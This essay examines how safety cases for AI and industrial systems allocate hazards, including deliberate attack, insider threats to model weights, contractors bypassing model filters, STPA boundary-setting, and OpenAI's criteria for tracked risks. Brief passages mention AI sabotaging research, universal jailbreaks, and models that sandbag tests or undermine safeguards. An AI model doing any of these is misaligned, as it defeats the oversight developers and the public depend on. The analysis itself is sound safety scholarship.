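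Builders often can't tell where a model's behaviour comes from either. Developers train some models on the output of others, from which they may pick up habits of refusal. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage", because few developers disclose it in a standard form. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, adds that a fine-tuned version may keep the original's functions but lose its documentation. It also found that 97.4 per cent of models came with no description of the kinds of AI system they suit. Builders who want to stay within a supplier's assumptions of use would therefore usually find none documented.

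Some companies disclose much more to downstream users than others, so the problem is not purely technical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclose a great deal to these users, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI disclose almost nothing. It attributes most of the variation to the companies' own choices. These studies measure what developers publish, and builders may still ignore good documentation.

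### Control and knowledge

One view is that whoever can control a hazard should be responsible for it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that only experts in the setting where a system will be used can decide what its role requires and which failures are tolerable. A model provider does not know, for example, whether a hospital has a pharmacist on duty at weekends. If it were responsible for hazards on every ward, it might refuse to supply hospitals at all. Schnurr warns that uncertain or excessive duties could have this effect in medicine, where AI might do a lot of good.

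The opposing view is that the upstream company often knows most. It has seen the model fail in training and in many other products, and it alone may know what changed in the latest version. It can also do the work with less total effort. If 1,000 builders each spend 50 hours finding the same weakness, they spend 50,000 hours on something the upstream company could have told them in a paragraph.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* considers control, foreseeability, benefit and capability when allocating duties. These criteria can point to different companies, but they conflict less than they seem to because disclosing a hazard and acting on it are separate duties. A model provider should disclose the hazards it knows about even if it can't control how a hospital ward uses the model. The hospital is responsible for controlling that use, though it may need the provider's help to understand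 the model. A developer that gives up control by publishing its weights should still disclose known failures. If anything, it has more reason to, since it can't correct them in other people's copies.

### What a valid handover needs

A company can properly leave a hazard out of its own safety case if another party has been told about the hazard, has agreed to manage it and is able to do so, and somebody verifies that it does. The notice must be specific. A builder told only to "test before use" would not know that a new version tends to omit drugs. A named person must have agreed to do the work, and downloading a file does not show agreement. The other party needs money, skill and access as well as authority. Suppliers can most easily skip verification, because their own part of the argument looks complete without it.

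For the medication tool, the model provider could announce each new version 60 days ahead, describe the changes it knows about, and keep the old version running in the meantime. The builder could agree in its contract to run both versions on 2,000 past discharges. At the rates above, it should expect about 2 omissions from the old version and 10 from the new one, which is a large enough difference to notice. The hospital would see the results and could refuse the change. If the provider will not keep the old version running, the builder can't honestly accept the hazard on these terms and should tell the hospital so before selling the tool.

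## Leaving deliberate attack out of safety arguments

The hospital's medication tool leaves drugs off its lists by accident. An intruder could deliberately make it leave drugs off one patient's list, on a night with no pharmacist on duty. The builder's trial on 2,000 past discharges would not reveal the danger, because the tool would behave normally until the intruder acted. Many safety cases leave out attacks like this, although the people who write them know that hospitals, factories and power plants get attacked.

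### Why safety and security grew apart

Safety engineers developed their methods on parts that wear out. If ten of a company's 10,000 valves stick in a year, it can estimate that a valve sticks about once in a thousand years of use. Next year's valves will probably behave much the same.

Attacks have no such rate. Attackers can wait until the crew is short-handed or a safety device is away for repair. If engineers close one way into a network, an intruder will look for another. Ten years without a break-in may mean that the defences are good, or that nobody has tried yet.

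Safety and security teams sometimes want opposite things. Fire safety calls for doors that unlock when the power fails, while a guard wants them to stay locked. A security team wants to install a software fix the day it comes out, but the safety team may have to repeat months of tests on the changed software.

Early standards separated safety from security. The first edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, appeared in 1998 and excluded precautions against unauthorised people who might damage those systems. The 2010 edition required engineers to consider malevolent action when identifying hazards. The first edition of ISO 26262, the standard for carmakers, appeared in 2011 and covered only malfunctions. Since 2018, ISO 26262 has also required companies to set up communication between their safety and security teams.

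The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 excluded sabotage because the analysts had no sound way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. This differs from excluding meteorite strikes, which analysts have estimated to be rare enough to fall below a frequency cutoff. The ASME and ANS standard for risk assessments also excludes deliberate threats. A nuclear plant's published core damage frequency therefore does not account for deliberate attack.

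American courts have disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may leave terrorism out of its environmental reviews. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), which concerned a spent fuel storage facility, the NRC argued partly that it could not quantify the risk. A federal appeals court held that this did not excuse the agency from considering the risk in other ways. In 2009 another appeals court sided with the NRC in a similar case, reasoning that relicensing a plant would not be a close enough cause of the harm from an attack on it.

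Some authors state that they leave out deliberate attack. In a 2020 report on automated driving, researchers at the University of York called security a prerequisite for safety and placed it outside the report's scope. Readers therefore know that the safety argument holds only if somebody has secured the vehicle. A company that follows the report still has to check that this has been done. If its safety team assumes that nobody can send the car false braking commands, the security team needs to know that.

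### How one intruder defeats two safeguards

Suppose a chemical plant has two independent shutdown channels, and each fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. The plant is unprotected only if both fail together:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that engineers maintain both channels from the same computer, so anyone who controls it can disable both. If q is the chance that an intruder has done this when the plant needs to shut down, then:

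P(both fail) ≈ 10⁻⁸ + q

If q is one in a million, the total is about 100 times the figure in the safety case. Making each channel ten times more reliable would hardly change the total. To keep the total within twice the original figure, q would have to be at most one in 100 million, and no record of past attacks could demonstrate that.

Safety engineers already allow for shared causes of failure, such as a flood or a design error, but an intruder can deliberately search for the part that both channels share, and may also be able to cause the emergency. If the plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, the original figures imply an unprotected emergency once in a billion years. But if intruders who can both disable the channels and overheat the plant succeed once in 10,000 years, accidents will happen 100,000 times as often as the safety case implies.

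In 2017, intruders put malicious software on the emergency shutdown controllers of an industrial plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the controllers had shut the plant down safely after a check between their redundant processors failed. The redundancy helped, but apparently only because the intruders had made a mistake.

Attacks can also spread in a way that random faults usually do not. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over some functions of a moving Jeep through its internet connection. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles because they all had the same weakness.

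### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators classify attackers by strength instead of frequency. A *design basis threat* describes the attackers that a plant's operator must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, vehicles, skills and any help from inside. The state writes it using intelligence about real groups and keeps the details secret. The operator plans its guards, barriers and computer defences to match, while the state is responsible for stronger attackers. In the United States, the NRC tests the operator's defences with mock attacks at least once every three years.

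The public part of the American rule covers well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die, as well as insiders, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but not war. In the 1960s, an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that they should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with a rule that operators need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and a court upheld it in 1968. Few people would want power companies to own anti-aircraft missiles, so some such limit is unavoidable.

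The dispute is over where to draw the line between attacks a plant must defend against and attacks it may leave out. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had removed some weapons from a draft threat after the industry objected. GAO thought this gave the appearance that the NRC had based the changes on what companies considered feasible to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do. If terrorists can obtain a weapon that guards cannot reasonably resist, leaving it out of the design basis threat protects nobody unless soldiers or police can arrive in time to take over, and an attack on a plant might be over in minutes.

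The best-known case is the deliberate crash of an aircraft, which the NRC left out of the design basis threat in 2007 because it held that the military and the aviation authorities were responsible for preventing it. The campaign group Public Citizen and the state of New York challenged this decision and lost in 2009. But that same year the NRC began to require designers of new reactors to analyse the crash of a large airliner. They must show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay protected. This division is sensible because thicker walls can help protect a reactor from an airliner, which guards cannot stop. The requirement does not cover existing plants, whose walls had already been built.

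The public cannot check most of this. If the exact threat that the defences are designed to stop were published, attackers would know how many people to bring. Outsiders therefore have to trust that somebody has planned for slightly stronger attackers.

### Putting attack back into the argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from an existing safety case and ask how security would affect it. At the chemical plant, the claim that the two channels are independent would need evidence that no single computer, password or supplier can change both. The claim that engineers tested the software would need evidence that the plant still runs the same software. Some of this evidence will expire. A lock that was adequate in 2020 may be inadequate in 2026 because attackers have better tools, even if nobody has changed the plant.

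Engineers have also developed methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) describes one that starts from the losses a system must avoid. Analysts list the commands that could lead to each loss, such as "keep heating" when the vessel is already too hot, and then look for ways the system could give that command, whether through a broken sensor or an intruder. They don't need to know how often attacks will happen. But the method doesn't rank what it finds, so a team that can't afford to address everything needs another way to choose.

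In *Integrating Cyber Attacks within Fault Trees*, Fovino, Masera and De Cian (2009) add attacks to the diagrams that safety engineers already use to calculate failure probabilities. For the plant, the diagram would have one branch in which both channels fail by chance and another in which an intruder disables them. The value of q in the second branch will be largely a guess, so it is more useful to work backwards, as above, to find how small q would have to be. If the answer is one in 100 million, the engineers should separate the maintenance computers instead of arguing about the estimate.

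UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. In the European Union, it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Under the related standard, ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is, for example by considering the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it would take. They therefore don't have to invent a frequency for attacks, but a rating can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a tool that makes a difficult attack easy.

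Since 2021, European certification rules have required makers of large aeroplanes to protect their systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. The FAA long imposed similar conditions on one aircraft design at a time, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule. The word "electronic" excludes bombs and hijackers, which separate aviation security rules cover. Airports and governments have accepted responsibility for those threats, so the exclusion is easier to defend than one that leaves nobody responsible for the hazard.

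### Which attackers an AI developer plans for

AI developers have to decide which attackers to protect their models against. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, just as anyone can with an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the kinds of thieves that its "ASL-3" security standard was meant to stop. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher.

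The list included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. It excluded states that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic said further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm these excluded attackers could already do. This reason differs from the one behind the design basis threat, because Anthropic did not claim that a government would stop them.

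This reason covers only the harm the thieves themselves would do with the model. A state might steal it for commercial reasons and then lose control of the copy, which could end up with the people the model helps most.

#### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An inexperienced engineer with the right permissions would therefore count as sophisticated. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its website as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

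The company gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they had little effect on the risk. For automated research, the company was worried that an AI system might sabotage it from within, which generally requires no theft.

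Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely even if the thief wanted it only for its commercial value, and that a less careful developer could use stolen weights to speed up its own research. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, because the policy did not explain what counted as a system that processes weights. The timing also made critics suspect that the company had not met its old standard, though they accepted that it might have done so with temporary measures.

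Their most damaging objection was about attackers the standard still covered. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic does not have to withstand misuse of the most powerful accounts, it is hard to see how it can be "highly protected" against criminals who might take one over.

The safeguards that the company reported that month partly address this problem. Anthropic required a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days. These measures make theft harder for insiders too, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* promised further work on sophisticated insiders. But the data limits were still preliminary, and the standard no longer required the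 company to show that its measures would stop sophisticated insiders.

#### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, so the weights are at most as secure as those companies keep them. Its policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argued that this promise included teams at the companies hosting the weights, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand them.

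Anthropic's deputy head of security answered that the May change had dealt with this. The answer makes sense only if "insiders" includes people at the hosting companies. One critic roughly estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas outsiders had thought the exclusion covered 50 to 100. If each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a thief use their access, the total risk would be less than 0.1 per cent per year for 75 people, but about 2.5 per cent for 2,500. The company's reading therefore makes its argument that there were relatively few insiders much weaker.

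The espionage Habryka described may well be unlikely, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could face prosecution and lose much of its business. That would have been a good reason to exclude it openly, but no such exclusion appeared in the 2025 policy.

#### Attackers in the 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models, which the company found too rigid. It describes the attackers that any developer should be able to argue it can withstand, and lists Anthropic's own plans separately:

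| What the model can do | Attackers to withstand, as a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses |
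| Automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Groups backed by leading states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of its own AI development |

The recommendations in the middle column go much further on insiders than the 2025 standard did, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused to meet them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

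The gap is clearest in the second row. The policy suggests that developers would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). That level is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND expects defences against insiders from the third level, so the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 fell short of the third level on insider defences.

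In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". In May 2026 the company doubted that isolating its systems from outside networks was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to match. Defending against the strongest attackers would normally require government help, and Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for such cooperation in 2023.

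In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors with legitimate access at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They stole no weights. For about two weeks, they could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, after an outside tip.

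The episode gives some support to the company's view that theft is not the main way to reach an unguarded model. It also shows that insiders can reach one without stealing anything, so a standard that covers only theft of the weights needs a separate argument for people who misuse their access.

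## Drawing the boundary around the technology or around its social setting

Analysts can draw the system boundary narrowly, around the device or the AI model, or more widely, to also include users, operators and managers, and perhaps regulators and the affected public. When contractors got hold of an access key to Anthropic's models, the hazard lay in how several companies had arranged access, so no test of the models could have revealed it. Analysts can find such hazards only if the boundary is wide enough to include those arrangements.

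### One triage tool, three boundaries

Suppose a company sells clinics an AI tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and marks each patient "urgent" or "routine". Analysts would find different hazards depending on where they drew the boundary:

| Boundary | What is inside | Hazards that become visible |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Software, inputs and outputs | It marks a heart attack as routine; it misses more urgent cases among people writing in a second language |
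| The clinic | Also nurses, doctors, managers and the queue | Nurses stop checking "routine" patients; there are more "urgent" patients than doctors can see; a manager cuts a nursing post because the tool saves time |
| The health system | Also other clinics, hospitals, funders, regulators and the public | Many clinics overload the same emergency department; people who can't use the online form wait longer; nobody pools the clinics' error reports, so a shared fault goes unnoticed |

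Say a clinic has 200 patients a day, of whom 10 are urgent. The tool correctly marks 9 of these as urgent, but also marks 19 of the other 190. The doctors can see 20 patients promptly and can't tell which of the 28 marks are right, so on average they promptly see:

9 × 20 / 28 ≈ 6.4 urgent patients

In the company's tests, the tool finds 90 per cent of urgent cases, but only 64 per cent of urgent patients get prompt care. If the tool found all 10 urgent cases, that figure would rise only to about 69 per cent. If the clinic found time for 28 prompt appointments, it would rise to 90 per cent. Cutting the false alarms from 19 to 11 would have the same effect, but the company would have to know the clinic's capacity to see that this was needed.

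The widest boundary also includes the combined effects of many sites. If 20 clinics each send five more patients a day to the same hospital, each clinic sees only a small increase, but the hospital gets 100 extra patients a day.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the best-known theory of why analysts should look beyond the device. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once brought ferries in Washington state to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved the parked cars, the devices worked as designed and disabled them, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

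Older hazard analysis methods divide a system into parts, ask how each might fail, and combine the answers. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do apart. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or software, receives feedback and gives instructions based on its model of what is happening. Accidents occur when control is inadequate, often because the model is wrong.

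Controllers also have controllers above them. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses American drug safety as an example. Congress funds and oversees the FDA, which approves drugs and sets their labels. Manufacturers run trials, doctors prescribe, and both report side effects to the FDA. Inside the FDA, the office that analyses those reports can recommend withdrawing a drug, but only a different office can order the withdrawal. An analyst who studied only the drug would miss that weakness. Leveson remarks that the structure looks strong as designed but has not always worked.

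### How STPA sets the boundary

Leveson's method for finding hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The security method that she and Young proposed is a version of it. For the triage tool, the four steps would be:

1. **Define the purpose.** The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying in the queue. The analysts choose the system and its boundary, then list hazards as conditions of that system, such as "an urgent patient waits more than ten minutes".
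2. **Draw the control structure.** A diagram shows who or what controls whom, and what feedback comes back. The manager sets staffing, the nurse decides who goes first, and the tool advises the nurse.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
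4. **Explain how each could happen.** The nurse might send a patient to the back of the queue because she believes the tool has checked his heart rate, when it has read only his description.

Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary in the first step to include the parts over which the designers "have some control". The designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is inside the boundary. They can't control the wind, and they may have no say over where the nearest city is.

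*Engineering a Safer World* admits that the boundary is arbitrary. Drawing it around what designers can control is useful because they can't remove a hazard they can't influence. But the book also recommends analysing the larger system before anyone designs the parts, because the cheapest remedy may lie elsewhere. For example, people tend to move closer to chemical plants over the years. The plant's designer can't stop them, but a local government can, through its planning rules. Similarly, an engineer who considers an automatic door by itself will worry about it closing on someone, but the door must also let people out if the building catches fire.

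The rule's weak point is the word "some". The triage company doesn't employ the nurses, but it can design a screen that shows how long each patient has waited, and it can refuse to sell to a clinic with too few staff. A company that wants a short list of hazards has a reason to understate its influence. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document any losses they explicitly exclude, which at least gives a reviewer something to challenge.

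They also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim warrants some caution because they developed the method and the comparisons come partly from their own workshops. A longer list of scenarios also isn't necessarily better, since the extra ones may be trivial.

### What wider analyses of AI have found

STPA has long included organisations. Leveson (2003) applied it to the equipment of a public water system and to the system's organisational and social parts. Researchers have since tried the same approach on AI.

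In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) considers software that predicts where crimes will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its predictions satisfy some measure of fairness. But if the police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and the next version of the model may learn from those arrests. An analyst can see this loop only if the analysis includes both the source of the data and the officers who use the predictions.

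Dobbe's other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deeply into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that analysts would have seen the need for safeguards, such as a proper way to contest decisions, if they had considered what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. This is easier to say in hindsight, and he doesn't test whether analysts would have noticed beforehand. Still, measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have shown how much harm each error would do.

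In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, working with people who develop or use such systems. One system warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, another adjusts insulin doses, and the third generates images for storyboards. The researchers drew three boundaries for each system, mostly around stages of its development and use, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns.

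One hazard identified in the analysis of the sepsis alert was that a doctor could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect warning. This could happen even if the model passed an audit of its accuracy and fairness. The analysis also had to cover whether doctors were free to ignore the alert. If a hospital orders them to follow it, the software in effect controls the doctor, even though its code is unchanged. In several cases, the people who built a model could not send feedback to those who had collected its data.

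These hazards are plausible, and a test of the model alone would leave them out by design. But Rismani and colleagues didn't have a separate team carry out a narrow audit for comparison, and one researcher did most of the analysis. They acknowledge that other analysts might make different choices, and suggest having several people do the work and compare their lists. An earlier study of image generators, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), also warns that the choice of scope can drastically change the results.

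Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended STPA outward to data collection and model training, and inward to the model's separate layers. They tried this on an automatic emergency brake. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses STPA to study how measures for controlling a potentially uncooperative AI system could fail, but calls for more work on costs and benefits before anyone decides whether developers should adopt the method.

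Dobbe (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which is a survey by 96 experts. He argues that people can design safety into a whole system but never solely into a model, so "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He is right that a reliable model can be dangerous in a badly run clinic. However, a model that refuses to help anyone make nerve gas is less dangerous in almost any setting, so some properties of models deserve their own safety arguments.

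### York's BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York try to connect the narrow and wide arguments in a single safety case. They call their approach balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means considering safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. "Integrated" means linking the technical and social arguments so that a reader can trace one to the other. "Grounded" means following established safety practice, such as putting more effort into larger risks.

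It links three methods that York had already published:

- An argument about the machine learning model (AMLAS) shows that the model meets the safety requirements it has been given.
- An argument about the system in its operating environment (SACE) sets those requirements and shows that the system as a whole is safe enough. York's guidance on operating boundaries for automated vehicles belongs to this method.
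- An ethical argument (PRAISE) takes the risk that remains and asks who bears it, who benefits, and whether people keep enough control over their own lives.

For the triage tool, the clinic's needs would determine how many urgent cases the model may miss. Test results would show whether it meets that limit. The ethical argument would then address which patients' urgent cases the model misses.

Suppose the tool misses 5 per cent of the 900 urgent patients who write in their first language and 30 per cent of the 100 who write in a second language. That is 45 misses in the first group and 30 in the second, so a tenth of the patients account for 40 per cent of the misses. The company then retrains the model, and the rates change to 3 per cent and 40 per cent. Total misses fall from 75 to 67, so a safety case that counts only the total would show an improvement, even though the patients who were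 already worst off are now in more danger. Under the BIG argument, the company would have to justify that distribution or change it.

York's announcement, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), promises to bring the entire safety argument together. The argument's effect on people's safety is as uncertain as that of safety cases in general.

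### The case for a narrow boundary

A developer can be held to a claim about its own software because it can test the software and fix what fails, but it can't promise that a clinic will never cut a nursing post.

Large arguments are also hard to check. Two careful reviewers disagreed about even a nine-page argument on European airspace. A case that covered software, staffing, hospital funding and social justice would need reviewers from several professions, and each might assume that another had checked the difficult part.

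Social claims can be too vague to test. For example, no result would clearly refute "the tool supports fair access to care". Leveson warns in her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, against letting "sociotechnical" become an empty term. The company could instead claim that the tool misses no more than 7 per cent of urgent cases in either language group. Testing even this claim takes a lot of data, because if the true miss rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 100 urgent patients could easily give a result anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent.

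Rismani and colleagues admit that STPA misses much of how people work together, such as when two doctors reach a decision jointly, because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. They also found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for the image generator. They had to narrow it to making and sharing a particular output before they could identify which hazards anyone could control.

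The wider boundary is also not always the more cautious one. The hospital managers who praised a drug dispenser that had frozen could do so only because they counted the staff who worked around it as part of the system. When the system includes people, a company can take credit for the harm they prevent as well as blame for their mistakes.

### A narrow argument with demands on its surroundings

A developer can keep its argument narrow and state what the setting must provide. The triage company might claim that its tool is acceptably safe for adults, provided that the clinic can see 28 patients promptly for every 200 who arrive, has a nurse check each "routine" patient within half an hour, and reports every urgent case that the tool missed. These conditions resemble the contracts that join modular safety cases, except that some of them place demands on people and budgets.

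The arrangement works if the clinic can meet the demands, someone can tell when it doesn't, and that failure leads to a change. In Leveson's terms, a demand is an instruction that needs feedback. The tool could count its "urgent" marks each day and alert the manager when they exceed the number of prompt appointments. If the clinic ignored the alerts for a week, the company could suspend the service, provided the clinic had another way to sort patients.

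The arrangement works badly if a demand conflicts with the reason for buying the product. A clinic that bought the tool to save nurses' time won't readily spend that time rechecking patients. The company probably knows this from its sales material, and should test the tool with the staffing clinics will actually have.

Some hazards also belong to no single clinic. All 20 clinics could meet every demand and still send the hospital 100 extra patients a day. People who can't use the online form never reach the tool, so they won't appear in the company's tests or a clinic's error reports. Only an organisation with authority over the whole area, such as a regional health authority, can add hospital beds or require every clinic to keep a telephone line open.

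That organisation would need to make the wide argument itself, using the narrow ones as evidence. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the designers of a chemical plant a similar duty to supply the information local governments need to plan for emergencies. For the triage company, this would mean estimating how many extra patients each clinic will send to hospital and supplying that estimate before the clinics switch the tool on.

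## Which dangers frontier AI safety frameworks leave out

A company that sells a triage tool can list most of the ways the tool might hurt someone, because it knows what clinics will use it for. The developer of a general AI model doesn't know all the uses people will find for it, so it picks a few dangers in advance and publishes them in a frontier safety framework, its policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's framework, for example, includes rules on which thieves its security must stop.

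The developer then sets thresholds, runs tests and prepares safeguards for the dangers on its list. If a danger isn't on the list, nothing in the framework would normally delay a release because of it.

### How OpenAI chooses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, OpenAI works out how a model could lead to severe harm and sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The closest thing in the framework to a safety case is a report that staff compile before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. It covers the safeguards against each route to harm, evidence of how well they work, and the remaining risk.

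Tracking a danger can change what a company does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded after further tests in the following weeks that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

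OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. To see how they work, suppose a group uses a chatbot during an epidemic to hold a million private ten-minute conversations meant to talk people out of a vaccine.

1. **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Here people refuse the vaccine, catch the disease and die.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions, but a changed answer on a questionnaire is not yet a refused injection.
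3. **Severe.** The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. If the campaign dissuades 5 per cent of its targets and 1 in 100 of those die as a result, it kills 500 people and falls short. A campaign ten times larger would qualify.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that group's resources. Propaganda is old, but a million such conversations would occupy about 100 full-time staff for a year.
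5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. The deaths would come over months, and health authorities could answer the campaign in the meantime.

The campaign fairly clearly meets the first and fourth criteria but could fail any of the other three. A manipulated election would do worse on severity, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and the manipulation may cause none of them.

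OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's 2025 text has close equivalents of four of them, but not of measurability.

Requiring all five criteria also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose assessors correctly recognise that a dangerous capability meets each criterion nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. They will then recognise that it meets all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and so wrongly drop about two in five of the dangers that belong on the list. The errors probably aren't independent, but the way they can accumulate is a reason for developers to be wary of dropping a danger that narrowly fails one criterion.

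### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI named persuasion among the risks it planned to track, alongside cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying that its framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't go through the criteria one by one or give an example of a persuasion risk it had considered and rejected.

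The difficulty of measuring persuasion was probably not the whole reason, because OpenAI had been measuring it. In August 2024 it rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text as a medium risk. Outside researchers have since run much larger experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured how far the conversations changed their opinions. Further training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results show that a developer can compare one model's persuasiveness with another's, though they don't establish that a model could cause thousands of deaths.

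OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Handing the danger over to other teams and policies is better than dropping it without comment, and investigators who close down a propaganda network do reduce the risk. But none of these measures requires OpenAI to find out before release whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last one. OpenAI also updated the Model Spec in October 2026, so anyone relying on the 2025 handover has to check that the new text still covers what the old one did.

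### Nuclear weapons as a research category

In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, its "research categories", which covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its criteria for tracking. The other four categories cover models that act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform in tests, survive and copy themselves independently, or undermine safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities and develop ways of measuring them. Some also affect its work on tracked capabilities. For example, if a model has reached a tracked threshold and can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards has to allow for that ability.

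OpenAI gave two reasons for moving nuclear weapons out of the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. A bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Much of the necessary knowledge is also classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

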